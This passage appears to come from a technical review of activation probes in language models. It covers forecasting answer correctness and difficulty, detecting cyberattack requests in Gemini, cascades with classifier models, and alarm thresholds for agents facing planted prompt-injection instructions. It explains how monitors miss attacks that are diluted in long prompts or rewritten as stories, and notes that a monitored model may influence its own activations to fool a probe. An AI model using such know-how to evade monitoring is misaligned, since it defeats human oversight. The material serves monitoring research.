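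Afzal and colleagues trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would answer maths problems correctly when reasoning in text. Half the solutions in the data were correct. The probe predicted success from the activation at the end of the prompt with 60 to 76% accuracy, compared with 54 to 69% for a BERT classifier given only the text. The margin was under three points on Chinese school problems, and part of it may be luck, because the probe's scores seem to come from whichever of 33 layers scored best on the test set.

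Probes can also predict correctness on multiple-choice questions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a standard probe on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that Ashok and May also used. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80.

| Study and questions | Options | Written reasoning before the answer | Result |
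|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and May, eight question sets | 2 | Yes | Near guessing |
| Huang and colleagues, MMLU | 4 | No | AUROC 0.80 |
| Afzal and colleagues, AQuA (algebra) | 5 | Yes | 60–65% accuracy |
| Afzal and colleagues, olympiad and school problems | None | Yes | 67–76% accuracy |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, trivia | None | No | AUROC 0.73–0.83 |

The task is the remaining explanation for the difference, because all these probes read the end of the prompt and every study labelled answers as right or wrong. The signal remains in tasks with only answer options or only written reasoning, but AQuA has both and gave Llama's weakest result.

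Answer options add noise because a model can guess correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of two-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of those right answers are lucky. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model knows the answer would have an AUROC of only 0.875. If the model knew just 20% of the answers, the AUROC would be 0.67. So guessing lowers the highest AUROC a good probe can reach, but wouldn't reduce it to chance. Reasoning also adds error, because the model can go wrong after the probe has read the activation. Guessing and reasoning together are the most likely explanation, but Ashok and May give no figures for this test, so it may also have had some other flaw. Running the same questions with and without options, and with and without reasoning, would show whether this explanation is right.

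Probing later in the solution did not always help much. Afzal and colleagues also trained probes at every tenth of the written solution. For Llama, the probes' accuracy on AQuA rose from 60% before the solution to 69% at its end, but on the other two sets it changed by less than two points. For Mistral on AQuA, accuracy jumped from 67% to 80% at the very end. Mistral often wrote in its failed solutions that the question or its options might be wrong, so by then some failures were recognizable from the text itself.

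Confident mistakes remain hard to catch. The trivia probe gave the Milne answer one of its highest scores for a wrong answer, and it gave its lowest scores to questions that models answered with "I don't know". The probe may therefore measure something closer to confidence than to correctness.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

A probe can also predict how hard a problem is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tested 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They used 500 problems from each of three sets: AMC, a school maths competition; Codeforces, a site for programming contests; and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The difficulty ratings are based on human results for AMC and Codeforces, and on the results of many language models for GSM8K. The ratings use item response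 theory, which infers a problem's difficulty from which test-takers solved it.

A linear probe predicted each rating from an activation near the end of the prompt. To measure the effect of model size, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

where ρ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, N is the number of parameters, and C and α are constants. The last column below follows from the fitted α.

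| Problems | Source of the ratings | ρ, weakest to strongest model | α | Shrinkage of the gap to ρ = 1 in a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | People | 0.82–0.88 | 0.045 | 10% |
| Codeforces | People | 0.52–0.81 | 0.066 | 14% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.37–0.58 | 0.020 | 5% |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how difficult a problem is for humans better than how difficult it is for models. But the two kinds of ratings cover different problems. The ratings of difficulty for models cover GSM8K problems, which may simply be harder to rank.

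A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed this confound by training probes for both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems. It measured model difficulty by how often the probed model succeeded. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. A linear model based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty but only 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rate, so much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording.

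The success probe predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, better than human difficulty ratings of the same problems did, so human difficulty isn't a good substitute for the model's own. But the probe got worse as the model reasoned for longer. Over three maths sets, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of problems solved from 87 to 92%, but reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for success from 0.78 to 0.64. A neural network probe recovered most of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76. But at high effort it predicted AMC success rates far worse than the linear probe did (0.11 against 0.40), so using a more complex probe doesn't reliably fix the problem.

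In their 2025 study, Lugoloobi and Russell also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct final answers, and fitted new difficulty probes after every step. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for the GSM8K ratings lost up to half their score in early and middle layers. After they subtracted the overall training trend, accuracy was higher at steps with better human-difficulty probes and slightly lower at steps with better GSM8K probes.

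The paper infers that difficulty estimates derived from models become misaligned as a model improves. But the GSM8K ratings describe difficulty for other models and stayed fixed throughout training. As Qwen improved, it may have come to struggle with different problems than those models did. The experiment therefore can't show whether Qwen became worse at representing its own chance of success. It also followed only one training run of a small model.

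### Transfer to other questions

Training a correctness probe requires questions with known answers, but the probe is most useful on questions whose answers are unknown, and these may differ from the training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets. They compared the probes with a text classifier that received a vector for each question from a separate OpenAI model, and with the confidence from 0 to 100% that each model stated when asked. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models, with the range for the probe.

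| Test questions | Probe | Range | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training set) | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

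The probe trained on trivia questions generalized well to cities, birth years and sums, less well to medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K word problems. It seems to fail on problems that take several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead describe a split between factual and arithmetic correctness, which doesn't fit the result for simple sums. Probes trained on GSM8K correctly classified 65 to 67% of answers, compared with about 50% for the trivia probes, so the activations contain some information about whether answers to these problems are correct.

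The text classifier did better than the probe on trivia and worse on most other sets. A stronger text classifier, based on decision trees, averaged 0.86 on trivia but also did worse elsewhere. It may have learned which trivia topics a model is weak on, which wouldn't help with arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of competence that the question's wording doesn't. But the probe and the text classifiers were also trained differently. The probe only takes the difference of two averages, so it is less able to pick up quirks of trivia. A fairer test would apply the same method to the text vectors.

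AUROC also doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another, which matters to an operator who wants yes-or-no predictions. On city questions, the trivia probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84. With a threshold chosen on trivia, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 77% for a probe trained on cities. The trivia probe ranked the city questions roughly correctly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The operator would need some labelled city questions to adjust it.

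Other studies found even less transfer. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets for three models with up to eight billion parameters. They used activations from the end of each answer, so their probes detect errors rather than forecast them. The probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those sets and biology or maths. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other factual sets, although the activations for each of those sets did contain a signal of correctness. On HaluEval, a set of questions with passages and answers, the same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, while a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Reversing the predictions would turn an AUROC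 of 0.18 into 0.82, but the operator would need labels to know that they should be reversed.

Transfer between tasks that use the same kind of reasoning is more promising. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes for eventual success transferred from GSM8K to OlympiadBench, a much harder maths set, and vice versa. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a similar pattern for predicting whether an activation from written reasoning works when patched into another run. Across 25 tasks, the average AUROC on an unseen task of the same reasoning type was 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 across types. For Llama, transfer between arithmetic and other types was even weaker.

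Several of these studies attribute failed transfer to the probes' directions for different tasks being nearly orthogonal, or at right angles. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from science questions, biology exams and TruthfulQA in five models. The cosine similarity was mostly below 0.17 in absolute value and never above 0.31. Azizian and colleagues call anything below 0.5 near-orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Probes with orthogonal directions can still work on each other's tasks. In Jiang's example of an activation that holds the same fact twice, the directions for the two copies are orthogonal and each works perfectly. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the similarity between two probes explained only 35% of the variation in how well they transferred.

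How well a correctness probe transfers to another dataset depends on the model as well as the task. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes between three datasets and measured how far they beat always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the margin fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points after transfer. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse on average than that guess.

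*The Confidence Manifold* concludes that transfer requires training a probe on multiple datasets together. But Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven datasets and still saw substantial losses on the seventh. When they included the seventh, a single probe did almost as well as the specialised ones. An operator who can label some examples of every expected task could therefore use one probe for all of them, but would have little assurance that it would work on unexpected tasks.

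### Features with a causal role

An ordinary probe can use any part of an activation that correlates with correctness. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the parts the model uses to compute its answer, because they expected these to remain informative on unfamiliar inputs.

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies within a given range. An algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable. To find where the model stores such a variable, the method runs two prompts and replaces part of the first prompt's activation with the same part of the second's:

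r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Q selects the part to replace. If Q selects the first of two numbers, r_base = (1, 5) and r_source = (−1, 2) give r_new = (−1, 5). Training adjusts Q until these swaps change the model's answers as the algorithm predicts.

Counterfactual simulation then estimates whether the answer to a new prompt is correct:

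1. The model answers the new prompt.
2. The researchers copy the causal variable from that run into several other prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.
3. For each of these prompts, the algorithm gives the answer that should follow if the copied variable has the value implied by the model's answer in step 1.
4. The score is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer.

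If 18 of 20 swaps work as expected, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly, so its answer is probably wrong.

Value probing avoids the repeated runs. It trains a classifier to identify the variable's value, such as "above the lower bound" or "not above", and uses the probability of the most likely value as the score. A score of 0.55 means the value is ambiguous, which again suggests an error. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training.

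Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tasks were price ranges, MMLU, finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming the country a city is in, and refusing to identify passages from Harry Potter. They changed each task's prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate but kept the task the same. Half the test answers were right and half were wrong. The table shows one change per task, with AUROC on familiar prompts followed by AUROC on changed ones.

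| Task and change | Ordinary probe | Output probability | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Country of a city, examples from one country | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
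| MMLU, a distracting extra option | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased request | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt. It did very well on some familiar prompts but lost much of its advantage when the prompts changed. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes.

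This comparison changes both the features and the method, so it can't separate their effects. A further test changes only the features, by training the same kind of probe on the causal variable. In MMLU and Harry Potter, where the variable is already at the last token, the two probes scored almost the same. In the other three tasks, the average AUROC on changed prompts was 0.81 for the causal location and 0.70 for the last token, so location helps. But value probing, which also uses causal features, averaged only 0.75 over all ten changes, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary probe. Much of the strength of counterfactual simulation must therefore come from the repeated swaps.

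With 20 swaps, the method takes about 20 times as many model runs as producing the answer. It can't start until the answer exists, so it detects errors rather than forecasting them. It also requires a known algorithm for the task. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues only had a mechanism for choosing among options, regardless of subject, and on familiar questions their method did slightly worse than output probability.

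The unfamiliar inputs were also variations on known tasks, so the study doesn't show that a causal feature found in one task predicts correctness in another. A sound mechanism can still produce a wrong answer. For example, if a model firmly associates a city with the wrong country, the swaps should work perfectly and the wrong answer should get a high score.

### Output probability and stated confidence

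Output probability requires no training, and the model already computes it when producing the answer. On familiar MMLU questions, where the answer is a single letter, it predicted correctness as well as the ordinary probe. It is less stable elsewhere. In the Harry Potter task, the probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.93 when the passages were longer and 0.49 when the request was rephrased. Results also depend on temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over tokens when raised. Raising it from 1 to 2 improved the score from 0.71 to 0.76 when MMLU's options had new labels, but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.68 when there was a distracting option.

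A model's stated confidence usually predicted correctness less well than a probe did. In the trivia study, some models' stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.50 on several datasets, perhaps because they stated the same confidence for nearly every question. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success on simple sums with an AUROC of 0.91, better than the probe's 0.84. An operator should therefore test a model's stated confidence before training a probe.

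Probes have the clearest advantage when a decision has to be made before there is an answer, such as which of several models should handle a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their success probes to choose the model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their system matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. They found that the quality of the success estimates limited the system more than the rule for choosing a model did. But the probes were trained on examples from MATH, so the savings may not carry over to new kinds of questions.

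## Detecting harmful requests in a deployed model

Some companies now use probes to monitor their products for misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the monitor that Google has deployed in Gemini. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes that flag misuse while its Claude models generate a response.

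The Gemini probes are used for detection rather than forecasting. A second language model could do the same job, but one about as capable as Gemini could double the cost of each request. A probe adds very little cost because Gemini already computes the activations. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because users can bypass its safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks.

### Why security questions are hard to classify

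DeepMind's data includes an attack prompt about how to execute a SQL injection, a common way to break into databases, and a harmless prompt about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in the company's software. Both are about how an attack works, and people who defend computer systems often ask such questions. Many ordinary programming requests look similar too.

The wording of a request may not be enough to tell whether it is harmful. Anthropic, describing the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, points out that professionals who test a company's defences break into systems and write exploits, as attackers do. Their work is legitimate because of who they are and who authorised it, and a prompt may not include that information. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests it would prefer to allow, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It does not say whether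 the classifiers it uses for this are probes.

The DeepMind team cared most about avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic. They combined the error rates on their test sets into one weighted error,

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They set each probe's threshold to minimise this error on validation data.

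The weight of 50 makes sense because attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are attacks, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point flags about 10,000 more harmless requests, while raising the miss rate by one point misses only one more attack. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a monitor that catches 91 of the attacks also raises about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 is real.

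### Combining the activations of a long prompt

The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, about 3,200 in total, including 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. But users also paste entire code repositories into Gemini. To imitate this, the team added public code to short requests until the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

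A probe has to condense all these activations into one score. Let x_j be the activation at token j of a prompt with n tokens. The score of the mean-pooled linear probe is

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector y_j. The attention probe then learns two vectors. One, v, gives each token a score, and the other, q, determines how much that score counts:

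f = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, uses max pooling:

f = max_j (v·y_j)

The rolling-mean probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages:

f = max_t [ Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j) ], with j running from t − 9 to t

These formulas describe a single "head". The team's probes have several, usually ten, each with its own v and q.

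To see why length matters, suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that score 8 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when its overall score is above zero. The attention probe gives each harmful token about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Probe | Score with 100 other tokens | Score with 999,900 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | −0.999 |
| Attention | 7.9 | −0.87 |
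| MultiMax | 8 | 8 |
| Rolling mean | 8 | 8 |

In the long prompt, the harmful passage makes up one ten-thousandth of the tokens, so it raises the mean by only 0.0009. Attention gives the passage 1.5% of the total weight, which is still far too little to keep the score above zero. That would require each harmful token to have about 1,250 times the weight of an ordinary one, and training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward such extreme weights.

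Max pooling is also more likely to cause a false alarm on a longer prompt, because any token can produce a stray high score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless 200-token prompt sets off a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of a stray high score, unless the stray token also has most of the weight in its window.

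All of these probes can run without storing the activations. For the attention probe, the team keeps a running average A and the total weight so far. When a new token arrives, A changes to

A + β(v·y − A)

where β is the new token's share of the updated total weight. The cost of the probe therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

### Results on long prompts

The table shows error rates in percent. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also included as a classifier, using a written instruction to judge each prompt.

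| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed rewritten attacks | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
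| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-mean probe (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled and attention probes catch most short attacks but miss nearly all long ones. The rolling-mean probe, which the team selected for further experiments, misses 3.0% of long attacks. This is seven prompts if the test set has 231 long attacks, a size that fits the reported percentages. The probe misses 8.6% of short attacks, but these contain different requests, so the difference doesn't mean that length makes attacks easier to detect.

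Comparing the selected probe with the attention probe is fairer than comparing it with the linear one. In a separate test on ordinary classification tasks, the linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. The team attributes the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. The attention probe was among the best on those tasks, where training and test data came from the same source, so its failure on long attacks seems to come from the distribution shift.

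Training the attention probe on long prompts also solves the problem, but training then costs 22 times as much. The long prompts' activations don't all fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to build a system that continually swaps data in and out. The selected probe has nearly the same weighted error without training on any long prompts.

The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and found ones that, like MultiMax, use the highest score over all tokens. The search used some long prompts to score the designs, so the probe's success on long prompts is less surprising.

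### How firm the comparison is

Flash has a lower weighted error than the selected probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. A variant of the rolling-mean probe also has a higher error than Flash, at 2.50%, although the paper states that this variant outperforms all the language models. The reported weighted errors match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still have the lower error, at about 3.1% against 4.2% for the selected probe.

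The ranking depends on how heavily the metric weights missed attacks. In an earlier version of the metric, the team gave misses a fifth of the weight and adjusted the thresholds to match. The selected probe then beat Flash, 0.88% to 1.32%, partly because Flash gives only a yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. But with those thresholds the probe missed 70% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 42% under the later version. The team found the earlier miss rates too high, so it changed the weights.

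The error bars for the probes and Flash are wide and measure different things. For each probe design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. A probe's error bar shows how much the result might change if the team repeated this process. Flash's error bar shows only the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Neither covers both sources of uncertainty, so the data can't establish a precise gap between the probes and Flash.

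The evidence on probe design is stronger. In simulated repetitions of the selection process, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time, which is about chance. Changing the design also helped more than choosing a good starting point. A typical probe had an error of 6.4% with the linear design and 2.5% with the best design, while choosing the best of 100 starting points by validation error lowered the error by 0.8 points on average.

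No probe did best on every kind of shift. A probe trained with attention but used with MultiMax missed only 2.7% of multi-turn attacks and 3.9% of rewritten ones, but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe handles long prompts well but misses twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the monitor.

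### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It has two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. With t₀ = −2 and t₁ = 3, for example, the system allows a prompt that scores −4, flags one that scores 5 and sends one that scores 1 to Flash.

To find good thresholds, the team starts with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. It then assigns the prompts with the lowest and highest scores to the probe in steps, each time choosing the one that adds the least error per language model call saved. The error can fall at first because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can have a lower error than either classifier alone.

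The best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper reports that 8% of prompts go to Flash in the main text, but about 3% in an appendix. The cost fits the 3% figure better, unless the prompts that go to Flash are unusually short.

The size of the gain in accuracy is also uncertain, though the saving in cost is much clearer. Most of the error bars overlap, and the team varied the thresholds and reported the best result on the test data, which makes the cascade look somewhat better than it is. The cascade's error bar also relies on a formula that treats its error as a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's errors. The formula doesn't fit the reported result, because the cascade's error is lower than both and a weighted average can't be.

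### Conversations with high stakes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested a similar cascade in 2025, with probes that detect a broader category of conversations, those in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Examples include requests for medical or investment advice, which need not be malicious but which an operator may want to examine more closely.

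The researchers trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o. At first GPT-4o relied too much on telltale words to convey how much was at stake, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to remove examples in which single words revealed the stakes.

They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health. Five of the six contain natural text. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. Their AUROC averaged more than 0.91 over the test sets, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as classifiers. The probes needed about a million times less computation than those models, assuming that Llama was already processing the conversation.

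This is good evidence that a probe can generalise from synthetic to real text, though the test is easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. Human labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's, but the researchers had removed cases that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous. Half of the remaining test conversations were high-stakes, a much larger share than in ordinary chatbot use.

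The AUROC also doesn't show how many high-stakes conversations both methods miss when false alarms must be rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

Their cascade sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. They used the median rather than a probability of 0.5 because the probe was not well calibrated. For one fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters, checking 40% of the conversations worked as well as checking all of them. The cascade performed almost as well as the strongest language model with a fraction of the compute.

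The best way to combine tokens also differed from the one in the Gemini study. Mean pooling and attention did better than taking the maximum on most of the test sets, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. A cyberattack request, by contrast, can be a single sentence in a million tokens of code. An operator therefore needs to know how much of the text is likely to show the property before choosing a probe design, and should test the probe on inputs as long as those users will send.

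### Wording that misleads a probe

Despite the filtering, a single word could make the high-stakes probe misclassify a message. It flagged a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Humour could lower the score of a serious request. A harmful request could also score lower when it followed a harmless one about a holiday in Barcelona, which is a small version of the dilution problem in long prompts.

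*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a stronger dependence on style in probes for malicious prompts, which relied on trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. In one set of results, the probes were 99 to 100% accurate on four common test sets, but only 18 to 37% accurate after the researchers controlled for these superficial patterns. High accuracy on a standard collection of harmful prompts may therefore mean only that the probe detects how such collections are written.

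More varied training data can help. The high-stakes probe improved significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. With more examples, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversations.

In another approach, the operator adds an instruction after the user's message, such as a request to judge whether the message is malicious, and the probe reads the resulting activations. The model processes this instruction on a temporary branch of its stored computation, so the instruction doesn't affect the reply. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) notes that Tillman and Mossing had earlier found that such instructions improve monitoring on unfamiliar data. It compares a series of instructions to test whether the benefit comes from asking for a classification at all or from naming the specific criterion.

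### From scores to alarms for agents

Alarms are harder to manage when a model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row. In October 2026, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined what happens when a monitor checks such an agent repeatedly. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

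If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Checks on the same task are usually related, so the true figure may be lower. The operator can't calculate it from the false-alarm rate of a single check and has to measure false alarms for whole tasks.

Gao therefore takes the highest score from each harmless task and sets the threshold using those maxima. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. If more than 5% of all harmless tasks would score above it, the chance that none of the m tasks did so was less than 0.95^m. This bound first drops below 5% at m = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Extra attempts at the same tasks don't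 count toward the 59.

One of Gao's tests used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which a tool's output contains a planted instruction that the agent should ignore. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, attempted each task ten times. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction, using activations from just after the agent received it.

A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. But when its threshold was set to give false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once.

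The threshold can also fail to carry over to new tasks. A probe on the last token used a threshold intended for a 10% false-alarm rate, but it flagged 14 of 75 harmless tasks (18.7%). If the tasks used to set the threshold had been like the test tasks, a result this bad would have had a probability of only about 0.2%. The test was small, with 38 positive tasks instead of the 40 or more Gao had planned, and it covered one agent and one type of attack, so it can't show how often monitors fail in general.

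In a second agent test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates to set the threshold. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. A dashboard would show a false-alarm rate of zero even though the monitor was effectively off.

Gao also reanalysed the high-stakes data. A monitor that combined activations with word-based features reached an AUROC of 0.96, but caught only 64% of high-stakes inputs when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, training a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the setting for 10% false alarms, this probe caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms, so choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would have given worse results at that setting.

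Models have some control over their own activations, so a monitored model may be able to influence the probe's reading. Updating the model can also shift the probe's scores, so even a well-chosen threshold may not suit the next version.

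## Whether a probe still works after the model is updated

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, but companies that deploy probes, as Google does with Gemini, keep changing their models. A goal of Pochinkov's agenda was to have predictors that still work on fine-tuned versions of a model. If a frozen probe, one that nobody retrains, doesn't work on the new version, the operator has to detect the failure and repair or replace the probe after each update.

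Some updates change a model much more than others. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have about 131,000 at a typical rank of 16. The operator can keep the correction separate or add it to W permanently, which gives a merged LoRA. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on a quantized model. Distillation fine-tunes a model on text that a stronger model generated.

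### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied twelve updates to the models without changing the probes. Five updates were forms of quantization, three were LoRA fine-tunes (on general instructions, safety and privacy), three were merged versions of those fine-tunes, and one was a QLoRA fine-tune on safety. Duan used six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different 85% of the training data. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 comparisons of a probe before and after an update.

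The probes monitored four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a text contains personal data, whether a situation has high stakes, and "refusal". The refusal probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", using the public test set XSTest. It doesn't predict whether the model refuses. All four are therefore properties of the prompt, so updating the model can't change the right answer. Predicting refusals would be harder, because safety fine-tuning changes both the activations and which prompts the model refuses.

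Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
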